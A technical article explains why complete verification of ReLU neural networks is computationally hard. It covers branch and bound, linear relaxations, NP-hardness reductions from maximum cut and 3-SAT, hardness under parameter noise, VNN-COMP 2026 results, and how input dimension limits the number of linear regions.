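# How input dimension and network size drive the cost of complete neural network verification

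## What a complete verifier has to decide

Neural network verification means trying to prove facts about how a trained network behaves across whole sets of inputs. An engineer may want to prove that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course, whatever the exact speeds and angles, or that an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly. These properties are much narrower than "the network is correct". Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a cat recogniser, for example, can't be proved correct because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat.

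Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every question of this kind, either by proving the property or by finding an input for which it fails. The time needed varies enormously. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, over whole regions of possible flight states. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, whereas image classifiers take thousands. Complete checks of image classifiers usually cover only a small neighbourhood of one image. The number of inputs is an obvious possible explanation for this difference, but the ACAS Xu networks are also small in other respects.

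### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input vector by the matrix, adds the biases, and applies the activation function to the result. The hidden layers of a ReLU network use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. Everything else in the network is affine, meaning that it only multiplies by constants and adds constants.

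Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that returns exactly the larger of its inputs, and a second network with the same structure but irregular weights. The second returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it looks like an approximate maximum. A few more evaluations would not prove that it stays close to the maximum over a whole range of inputs.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs (usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate) and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. In the most common kind, the local robustness query, the box contains every input within ε of a given image in each coordinate, and the condition is that the image's original label scores higher than every other label.

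*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reduces the many forms of condition to one, that a single output f(x) is positive everywhere in the box. If the condition is that a weighted sum of the outputs exceeds a number b, the paper adds a final layer that computes the sum and subtracts b. Extra max-pooling units, which return the largest of several values, handle "and" and "or". A positive minimum of f over the box proves the property, and if the minimum is negative, the input where f reaches it is a counterexample.

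### Proof, counterexample or neither

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verification algorithm as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The definition of completeness sets no upper limit on that time.

Testing evaluates the network at chosen inputs, so it can refute a property but cannot prove one over a continuous region. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". More sophisticated sampling does not remove this limit. SobolBox, a tool described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, spreads sample points through the input box and then searches around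 the most extreme outputs. It reports that a property holds when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. The tool's description calls these positive answers high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider.

An incomplete verifier computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be too wide. If the whole range meets the condition, the verifier has proved the property. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the property may still be true.

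The same competition gives some idea of what completeness adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately minimal. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, tries one round of incomplete bounds, and then stops. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, goes on to split the problem when its first bounds fail. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples against α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs against 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs has other causes. Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, and the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed the cases that simple bounds could prove. Still, most of the extra work seems to go into proving true properties.

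A verifier's software can also be unsound even when its algorithm is proven sound. The proofs assume exact real numbers, while tools and networks run in floating-point arithmetic, and tools have bugs. In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN has one incorrect answer or missing counterexample, and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound tool, has 94.

### Why a fixed pattern makes the problem easy

For a given input, each ReLU is either on and copies the number it receives, or off and returns 0. An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Within a region, no ReLU switches between on and off, so the whole network is a single affine function. The region is defined by linear inequalities in the network's inputs, one for each ReLU, because the number each ReLU receives is also an affine function of those inputs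 there.

Once the pattern is fixed, the query is a linear program, because it minimizes an affine function subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in time polynomial in its size. But a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N patterns. Katz and colleagues report that a naive encoding, which leaves a general-purpose solver to go through the cases, can produce all 2^N subproblems, and that this worst case also occurs in practice. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, the count would be about 2 × 10^90. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every query, and practical verifiers depend on ruling out large groups of patterns together.

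### Measures of size

A verification problem can be large in several ways. The input dimension d is the number of coordinates the network takes in. The free dimension is the number of those coordinates that a particular query lets vary, and it can be much smaller than d. Network size can be measured by width n (the number of neurons in each hidden layer), depth h (the number of hidden layers) or the total number of neurons. Developers usually advertise the number of parameters, which are the individual weights and biases.

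The number of ReLUs and the number of parameters grow at different rates. In a fully connected network, adding a hidden layer of n neurons after another layer of n neurons adds n ReLUs and n² + n parameters, so doubling n doubles the ReLUs and roughly quadruples the parameters. In convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, many neurons share one small set of weights, so judging a network by its parameter count can lead to underestimating the number of ReLUs.

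In the competition's benchmarks, networks with the same number of inputs can differ greatly in size. The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters, while a benchmark that chains an image generator to a second network that evaluates the image also has 5 inputs but up to 68 million parameters. The number of free inputs can also change while the network stays the same. Queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, free anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A claim that verification "does not scale to large networks" is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies whether the parameter count, the input dimension or the number of free inputs is large.

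### A network with two ReLUs, worked by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons. The first receives z1 = x1 − x2 and the second receives z2 = x2 − x1. The output is

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

Since z2 is always −z1, at most one of the two neurons is on, and y equals |x1 − x2|. The property to verify is that y is at most 1.5 on the whole unit square. It holds because the largest value of y is 1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). A verifier has to establish this without being given the absolute value formula.

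The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits forward one layer at a time. If x1 and x2 are in [0, 1], then z1 and z2 each lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, each value lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit of 2 is valid, but it is above 1.5, so it does not prove the property. The limit is too high because the interval calculation treats the two neurons as independent and allows both to reach 1 at the same time, which no input can cause.

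Both neurons here are unstable, meaning their computed bounds allow them to be on or off. When a neuron's bounds lie entirely on one side of zero, its state is fixed, and the verifier can replace it exactly with z or 0. Only unstable neurons loosen the bounds in this way, and a verifier can respond by splitting the problem into parts where it can compute tighter bounds.

One way is to split the input box. If x1 lies in [0, 0.5], then z1 lies in [−1, 0.5] and z2 in [−0.5, 1], so y is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. For x1 in [0.5, 1], the ranges of z1 and z2 swap and the bound is again 1.5. The bound on each half exactly meets the limit, so the property holds on the whole square. A stricter property needs more splits. While both neurons remain unstable, the interval bound on a box equals the sum of its two side lengths, so a limit of 1.2 can't be proved on either half this way. Splitting x2 in half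 as well gives four squares with a bound of 1 on each, which proves the stricter limit.

The other way is to fix the state of a neuron. If the first neuron is on, then x1 − x2 ≥ 0, which forces the second neuron off and leaves y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is off, then x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. These two subproblems are enough to prove either limit, 1.5 or 1.2.

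In the first of these branches, the bounding method has to use the new inequality x1 − x2 ≥ 0. If it only recomputes intervals from the original box, it still allows z2 to reach 1 and returns 2 as before. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, found that the general form of this problem can make a verifier incomplete. Some combinations of on and off neurons contradict each other, so no input produces them. Fast bound propagation may not detect this, and the search can then run out of neurons to split while a subproblem still has a failing bound and no counterexample. Their tool calls a linear-programming solver to check whether such a combination is possible.

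### Better bounds with no split

The verifier could also have replaced the intervals with something tighter. A linear relaxation encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and from below ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z. The three lines form a triangle around the bent graph. On [−1, 1] the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the upper lines of the two neurons gives

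y ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 + (z2 + 1)/2 = 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1,

because z1 + z2 = 0. The relaxation proves a bound of 1, the true maximum, without splitting anything. It succeeds where the intervals failed because it keeps each bound as an expression in z1 and z2 until the end, when the two cancel. Bunel and colleagues use a close relative of this network as their running example, and there too a solver with the triangle relaxation finishes before its search begins.

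The relaxation is still loose. At z = 0 the ReLU returns 0, while the upper line on [−1, 1] is at 0.5, and this gap can add up across neurons. With a third input, for example, six ReLUs can compute the sum |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x3 − x1| over the unit cube. Its true maximum is 2. The relaxation bounds each term by 1, which gives an upper bound of 3 (intervals give 6), so a verifier must still split to prove that the sum never exceeds 2.5.

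### The branch-and-bound loop

Nearly all current complete verifiers combine the two steps in a loop called branch and bound. In Bunel and colleagues' version, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems that starts with only the original query. It removes one subproblem, splits it, and computes a lower bound on f over each part. If the bound is positive, the property holds on that part and the verifier discards it. If the verifier finds an input with f below zero, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. All other parts go back on the list, and when the list is empty the property is proved. Verifiers differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they compute the bounds. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, is a special case of this scheme.

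On the three-input example, a verifier can use the triangle relaxation, solve the resulting linear programs, and fix the signs of x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x3 − x1, in that order, where it needs to. It then finishes with six proved subproblems, one for each ordering of the three inputs by size. Six ReLUs have 2^6 = 64 conceivable patterns, so the search handled only a small fraction of them individually.

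Each subproblem requires one round of bounding, which takes longer on a bigger network. But *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) observes that, for a given network and bounding method, the total time is often close to proportional to the number of subproblems. The time a complete check takes therefore depends largely on how many subproblems there can be and what determines that number.

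## Why exact verification is NP-hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This gives strong reason to think that no complete verifier can keep the number of subproblems, and therefore the running time, small on every query.

### NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with their length. An algorithm is usually considered fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the length, such as the square or cube. The length of a verification query is the number of digits needed to write down the network, the input box and the output condition. Bollig uses the standard convention that weights are rational numbers, with numerator and denominator written in binary.

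NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. The certificate is the choice itself, which is quick to check. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one question into another that preserves the answer. For example, if maximum cut reduces to verification, then a fast verifier gives a fast algorithm for maximum cut, which translates the graph and then runs the verifier. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete question. Finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them, which would mean P = NP. Most researchers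 think P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Deciding whether a query has a counterexample is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds for every input in the box is coNP-complete, because the answer is always the opposite. An algorithm that solves one problem also solves the other, so they take the same time to decide. However, a tool that reports a violation can supply the input as evidence, and anyone can check it by running the network. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every true property, and if one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers also doubt. The competition's rules have a similar asymmetry. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and they mention machine-checkable proofs that a property holds only as a longer-term goal.

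### Guessing the activation pattern

The counterexample question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues (2017) used the counterexample itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out a gap in this argument in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The check is fast only if some counterexample has reasonably few digits, and Katz and colleagues gave no reason why one should.

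Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, a list of N bits for N ReLUs, as the certificate. The checker writes the linear program for that pattern, with a variable for every input and every neuron, and adds the condition that the output violates the property. The program's size is proportional to the size of the query, so the check takes polynomial time. Any solution contains a counterexample, and any counterexample gives a solution to the program for its activation pattern.

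*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the longer journal version, also supplies the missing bound on the number of digits. When a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. So whenever a counterexample exists, a short one exists too, and the certificate Katz and colleagues proposed works after all.

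A family of verification queries can be hard only if the number of ReLUs grows. If that number never exceeds some constant, a verifier can try every activation pattern in polynomial time. With ten ReLUs, that means solving at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs the network has.

### Maximum cut as a verification query

It remains to show that the question is NP-hard, which takes a reduction from a problem known to be hard. Maximum cut is a convenient choice. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is NP-complete.

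Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a very simple network for this problem. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex and two ReLUs for each edge, and its output is

g(x) = Σ [ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi)] = Σ |xi − xj|,

where the sum runs over all edges {i, j}. Each edge contributes a copy of the two-ReLU network from the worked example above. A graph with V vertices and E edges becomes a network with V inputs, one hidden layer of 2E ReLUs and one output.

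Suppose every coordinate of the input x is 0 or 1. Then x describes a cut, with the vertices at 0 in one group and the vertices at 1 in the other. An edge adds 1 to the output if it runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't, so g(x) is the size of the cut.

The cube also contains fractional inputs, and the reduction works only if none of them gives a larger output than the best input of zeros and ones. When every coordinate except xi is fixed, each term |xi − xj| is a V-shaped function of xi, and the terms without xi are constant. Their sum g is therefore convex in xi, and a convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint. Moving xi to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, therefore does not lower g. Doing this for each coordinate in turn gives an input of zeros and ones whose output is at least as large as the original's, so the maximum of g over the cube is the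 size of the graph's maximum cut.

A complete verifier can check whether g is at most k − ½ everywhere in the cube. Cut sizes are whole numbers, so this bound fails exactly when the graph has a cut of size k or more. Writing down the network takes about as long as writing down the graph. A complete verifier that ran in polynomial time on every query would therefore solve maximum cut in polynomial time, and with it every other problem in NP.

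This network also shows that verification over a tiny input box can be as hard as verification over the full input range. The output depends only on differences between inputs, and on a cube of side ε placed anywhere, the maximum of g is ε times the maximum cut. The same question is therefore just as hard with the threshold scaled by ε.

### The triangle

The triangle is the smallest useful example. Its network computes |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x3 − x1|, the three-input function from the previous section. If three vertices are split into two groups, at least two share a group, so the edge between them does not cross from one group to the other. At most two edges can cross, and the true maximum is 2.

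A false property of this network is easy to refute. Evaluating the network once, at the input (1, 0, 0), gives an output of 2, which disproves "the output is at most 1.5". Proving the true property "the output is at most 2.5" requires a search, because the linear relaxation only gives an upper bound of 3.

On every graph, as in the two-ReLU example, the upper lines for each edge's pair of neurons add up to 1 whatever the inputs are. The relaxation therefore allows every edge to contribute 1 at every point of the cube, even where all inputs are equal and the true output is 0. Its bound is the number of edges, however they are arranged.

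The relaxation's bound can be far above the true maximum. In a graph with ten vertices and an edge between every pair, the relaxation gives 45, while the best cut puts five vertices on each side and has 25 edges. As such graphs grow, the bound approaches twice the true maximum. With 100 vertices, the network has 100 inputs and 9,900 ReLUs, and there are 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) ways to divide the vertices. A verifier may avoid checking each one by ruling out huge numbers of cuts together, and for this symmetric graph a short counting argument gives the answer. But the reduction makes it implausible that any method can find such shortcuts quickly for every graph.

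### From 3-SAT to one hidden layer

The first hardness proofs for ReLU verification started from the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

In their 2017 proof, Katz and colleagues gave the network one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values a, b and c becomes

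1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. An output y adds up the clauses. If the formula has m clauses, y equals m exactly when all of them are true.

This is correct when every input is 0 or 1, but the box also contains fractions. If every input is ½, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause returns 1 and y equals m for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. The network therefore needs an extra part that rejects fractional inputs.

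Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for this, with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. As Sälzer and Lange showed, every x between 0 and 1 passes that test. At x = 2ε, for instance, the result is 0. The same is true at x = ½, so with this test the reduction would class every formula as satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

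which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and negative everywhere in between. Requiring it to be 0 for every input repairs the proof. Katz and colleagues published a slightly different repair in an extended version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the result itself, only the argument for it.

Linear relaxation is as uninformative here as it is for maximum cut. On [0, 1], the upper lines of the two ReLUs in the corrected test add up to ½ at every x. The relaxation therefore allows every variable to be ½, and every clause then returns 1. A verifier that relies on this relaxation can't prove any formula unsatisfiable without splitting.

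The network just described has an output for every variable as well as y, but later work proved hardness for more restricted networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) summarises the earlier results. Katz and colleagues proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and no limit on the number of outputs. In 2018, Weng and colleagues showed that a single output is enough if the number of layers is unlimited, and that even approximating the answer is then hard. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They showed separately that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

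Froese and colleagues proved that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every set of allowed inputs that contains a full-dimensional ball, however small. They did this by studying surjectivity, the question of whether a network's output takes every real value, which is the complement of a basic verification task. In older results the input region is part of the query, so the difficulty could have come from an awkward choice of region. They conclude that it comes from the ReLU layer itself.

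### Hardness under parameter noise

All these networks are artificial, with weights like 1, −1 and ½ and many ReLUs in exactly opposed pairs. Hard queries may depend on such exact alignments, and a slight random change to the weights might make them easy. Something similar happens in linear programming. The simplex method is extremely slow on some specially built problems but fast in practice, which Spielman and Teng explained with smoothed analysis. In this analysis, an adversary chooses the worst problem, random noise slightly changes each number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise only.

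Soltanalian, in a single-author preprint from July 2026, applies the same idea to verification. Each weight or bias q becomes q + σZ, where Z is a standard normal random number and σ sets the noise level. The result is rounded to a fixed binary grid and clipped to between −2 and 2. The input box and output threshold are unchanged.

The theorem shows that no sound and complete verifier can run in expected time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of bits per coefficient and 1/σ on the noisy version of every network an adversary might choose, unless NP ⊆ BPP. That would mean every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm with a small probability of error, which researchers consider about as unlikely as P = NP. The theorem already holds at σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, coefficients between −1 and 1 before the noise, and at most three incoming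 connections per hidden neuron.

The proof uses another encoding of 3-SAT, with four ReLUs per clause and no separate test for fractional inputs. Each literal in a clause, with value ℓ, gets a neuron ReLU(ℓ − ½) with output weight ⅔. Each clause also gets a neuron ReLU((ℓ1 + ℓ2 + ℓ3)/3 − ⅓) with output weight −1. If k literals of a clause are true, its literal neurons add k/3 to the output. The clause neuron subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, and nothing when k is 0. So a true clause adds ⅓ to the output and a false clause adds 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. The maximum over the cube is therefore (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

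Ordinary 3-SAT leaves too small a gap for the next step. The best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula may fail only one clause, which makes the maximum only ⅓ lower than for a satisfiable formula with the same number of clauses. In a large network, the combined noise from all the coefficients can easily exceed that. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem that Håstad published in 2001, which shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others. A threshold halfway between, at 19m/60, leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

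Soltanalian's bounds imply that, even at the worst input, the noise shifts the output by no more than about 0.009m on average, a little over half the margin. Both the margin and the shift grow in proportion to m, and large departures from the average become exponentially rare as m grows, so the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Encoding the formula, adding noise and running a fast verifier for noisy networks with a time limit could then solve the original problem.

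The same gap limits how tight any polynomial-time bounding method can be, with or without noise. Suppose such a method always returned an upper bound within 10 percent of the true maximum. The bound would be at most 0.33m for formulas that are far from satisfiable and at least m/3 for satisfiable ones, so it could be used to distinguish the two. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bounding method therefore overestimates the maximum by more than 10 percent on some network.

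If Soltanalian's proof is correct, hard queries do not depend on exact coincidences between weights, because queries remain hard after noise destroys those coincidences. But the theorem covers only small noise, about 0.05 percent of a weight of 1. The noise also affects only existing connections, and each hidden neuron has at most three. In a fully connected version of the network, noise would affect as many as 12m² weights, and its combined effect could exceed a margin that grows only in proportion to m. The proof would need changes to cover that case.

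The adversary still designs the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise can't help a particular verifier. The preprint's numerical experiments don't test this either. For example, one confirms the expression for the maximum on 18 random formulas with 4 to 7 variables, which checks the encoding but not the theorem about running time. Training may well produce networks that don't even approximately resemble an encoded formula.

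### Verifiers on encoded 3-SAT formulas

The 2026 competition offers some evidence of how current tools handle networks of this kind. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed its SAT ReLU benchmark, which consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and one to five times as many clauses. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs (700 for the largest possible formula) and two outputs, one for the formula and one that rejects fractional inputs. Manino built the benchmark to catch bugs, since the correct answers are known in advance.

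A satisfiable formula gives a query with a counterexample, and an unsatisfiable one gives a true property to prove. The tools had 2.8 hours in total, or about 100 seconds per query on average. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proofs (of 50) | Counterexamples (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
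| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Tools receive a penalty for an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor competition results partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

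The four tools that solved every query all use branch and bound. Queries from an NP-hard family can therefore be solved in practice, at least at this size. The formulas are small by the standards of dedicated 3-SAT solvers, and they are random, whereas the hardness theorems concern worst-case formulas. The number of solved queries also does not show how quickly solving time grows between 2 variables and 100.

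The tools differ mostly in the proofs. NNV and n2v, which compute the set of reachable outputs layer by layer, found all 50 counterexamples but completed no proofs. ACT found all 50 and completed one proof. Even SobolBox, which only samples and optimises, found 49 counterexamples. This fits the difference in certificates, because a search can stop once it finds one satisfying assignment, while a proof must cover the whole cube.

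SuperSimple has 31 proofs on this benchmark, which is surprising because it never splits. If Manino's encoding relaxes like the corrected 3-SAT network above, simple linear bounds should not be able to prove any of these formulas unsatisfiable. SuperSimple also has 14 penalties here, so its proof count is poor evidence that simple bounds are enough for this benchmark.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

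NP-hardness describes how worst-case verification time must grow with query size. It does not give a running time for any particular network. The ACAS Xu networks have a fixed size, and these theorems do not rule out checking them in a minute. The theorems also do not show that hard queries are common among trained networks, which would have to be measured.

Each reduction uses one input per vertex or variable, so the queries become hard only as the number of inputs grows. A graph with five vertices has 16 possible cuts, and a formula with five variables has 32 possible assignments. A simple loop can check every case in either list almost instantly, even if the network that encodes the formula has thousands of ReLUs. These reductions therefore cannot produce hard queries for networks with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. Whether a different construction could do so with more neurons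 or layers depends on how many linear regions a network with few inputs can have.

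## How input dimension and depth limit the number of cases

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, but many of them may not be produced by any input. In the two-ReLU example above, no input turns both neurons on. The number of patterns that can occur depends on the input dimension d and the number of layers, and it can be far below 2^N when d is small.

### The cells of one layer

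Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes an affine function of the inputs and switches between active and inactive where that function equals 0. The inputs where it switches form a hyperplane, which is a point when the input dimension d is 1, a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. If the layer has n neurons, their n hyperplanes divide the input space into cells, each with its own activation pattern.

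Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven cells, so with two inputs at least one pattern never occurs. The general count comes from adding hyperplanes one at a time. The n − 1 hyperplanes already in place cut the new one into pieces, and each piece divides one existing cell in two. The new hyperplane is itself a space with one dimension fewer, so if R(n, d) is the largest possible number of cells,

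R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Solving this gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For a layer of 50 neurons the values are:

| Inputs (d) | Largest number of cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 25 | about 6.3 × 10^14 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1 × 10^15 |

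When d is much smaller than n, the count grows roughly like n^d/d!. Once d reaches n, every pattern can occur. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, so this count rules out no patterns for a first layer with 784 neurons or fewer.

R(n, d) is a maximum, and special arrangements have fewer cells. The triangle network from the previous section has three inputs and six ReLUs, so the maximum is R(6, 3) = 42 cells. But its neurons come in opposite pairs that share a plane, which leaves only three distinct planes, and all three contain the line x1 = x2 = x3. They divide the input space into six cells, one for each ordering of the inputs.

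The number of inputs that matters for the bound is the query's free dimension. If a query fixes all but three inputs of an image classifier, the points it allows lie in a three-dimensional slice of the input space. Each first-layer hyperplane either cuts that slice in a plane, misses it, or contains all of it, in which case the neuron doesn't switch there. The bound for three inputs then applies, even if the network takes 150,528 inputs.

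### Enumerating regions layer by layer

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives a different affine function in each first-layer cell, so its switching boundary is straight inside a cell but may bend where it crosses into the next.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that uses this structure to list all the linear regions. It keeps a list of regions, and for each one it stores the inequalities that bound the region and the affine function that feeds the next layer there. The list starts with one region, the whole input space. For each hidden layer, the algorithm goes through the current list and does the following to every region:

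1. It finds the hyperplanes where the neurons of the new layer switch, using the region's own affine function.
2. It lists all the cells of these hyperplanes.
3. For each cell, it adds the cell's inequalities to those of the region and checks with a linear program whether a full-dimensional piece remains. Many cells lie entirely outside the region, and the algorithm drops them.
4. For each remaining piece, it sets the neurons that are off to 0 and computes the affine function that feeds the layer after.

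Once the last hidden layer has been processed, the network is affine on every region in the list. Solving one linear program per output inequality for each region then determines whether the property holds on the part of that region inside the input box.

The first layer produces at most R(n, d) regions, and every further layer cuts each existing region into at most R(n, d) pieces. A network with h hidden layers therefore has at most R(n, d)^h regions, which grows no faster than n^(hd). The whole algorithm runs in time n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the query. (The paper counts the output as a layer, so its formulas have ℓ − 1 in place of h.)

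This running time is polynomial for any fixed number of inputs and layers, but the degree can be large. With 50 neurons per layer and two inputs, the bound is about 1.6 million regions for two layers and 2.1 billion for three. With five inputs, the bound is already 5.6 × 10^12 regions for two layers.

### Three inputs and 32 ReLUs

Exhaustive enumeration works on small networks, and Soltanalian used it to study how noise affects his encoded formulas. He used formulas with eight clauses on three variables. At four ReLUs per clause, each formula becomes a network with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. Trying every activation pattern would require solving about 4.3 billion linear programs.

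Soltanalian instead lists corners. The 32 hyperplanes and the six faces of the input cube divide the cube into small polyhedra, and the network is affine on each of them. An affine function on a bounded polyhedron reaches its maximum at a corner, and in three dimensions every corner is the only point shared by some three of the planes. The network therefore reaches its maximum at a point where three of the 38 planes meet. There are C(38, 3) = 8,436 ways to choose three planes. For each choice, his program checks whether the planes meet at a single point inside the cube. It evaluates the network at all such points and takes the largest output.

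He did this for 300 noisy copies of each of two formulas at each of ten noise levels, 6,000 networks in all. A separate mixed-integer solver checked 44 of them, and its results matched to within 8 × 10^−15. The method itself has no gaps, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic, so its answers are not strict proofs.

With the same method, the number of candidates grows quickly as inputs are added. In d dimensions, each corner is the intersection of d planes, and the box has 2d faces. With 32 ReLUs and five inputs, there are C(42, 5) = 850,668 candidates. With ten inputs, there are about 1.6 × 10^10, and trying every activation pattern would involve fewer cases.

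### Two meanings of "fast for few inputs"

For a network with d inputs and width n, a running time like n^d is polynomial in n for each fixed d, but the exponent rises with d. A running time like 2^d · n² also grows exponentially with d, but the exponent of n stays at 2. Doubling the width multiplies n^d by 32 for five inputs and by 1,024 for ten, while it multiplies 2^d · n² by 4 for any number of inputs.

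Parameterized complexity theory measures running time in two or more quantities at once, here the input dimension d and the query length L. Verification would be fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm ran in time f(d) · L^c, where f can be any function but c is a constant that does not depend on d. It belongs to the larger class XP if the exponent may depend on d, as in L^f(d). Region enumeration shows that verification is in XP for any fixed number of layers.

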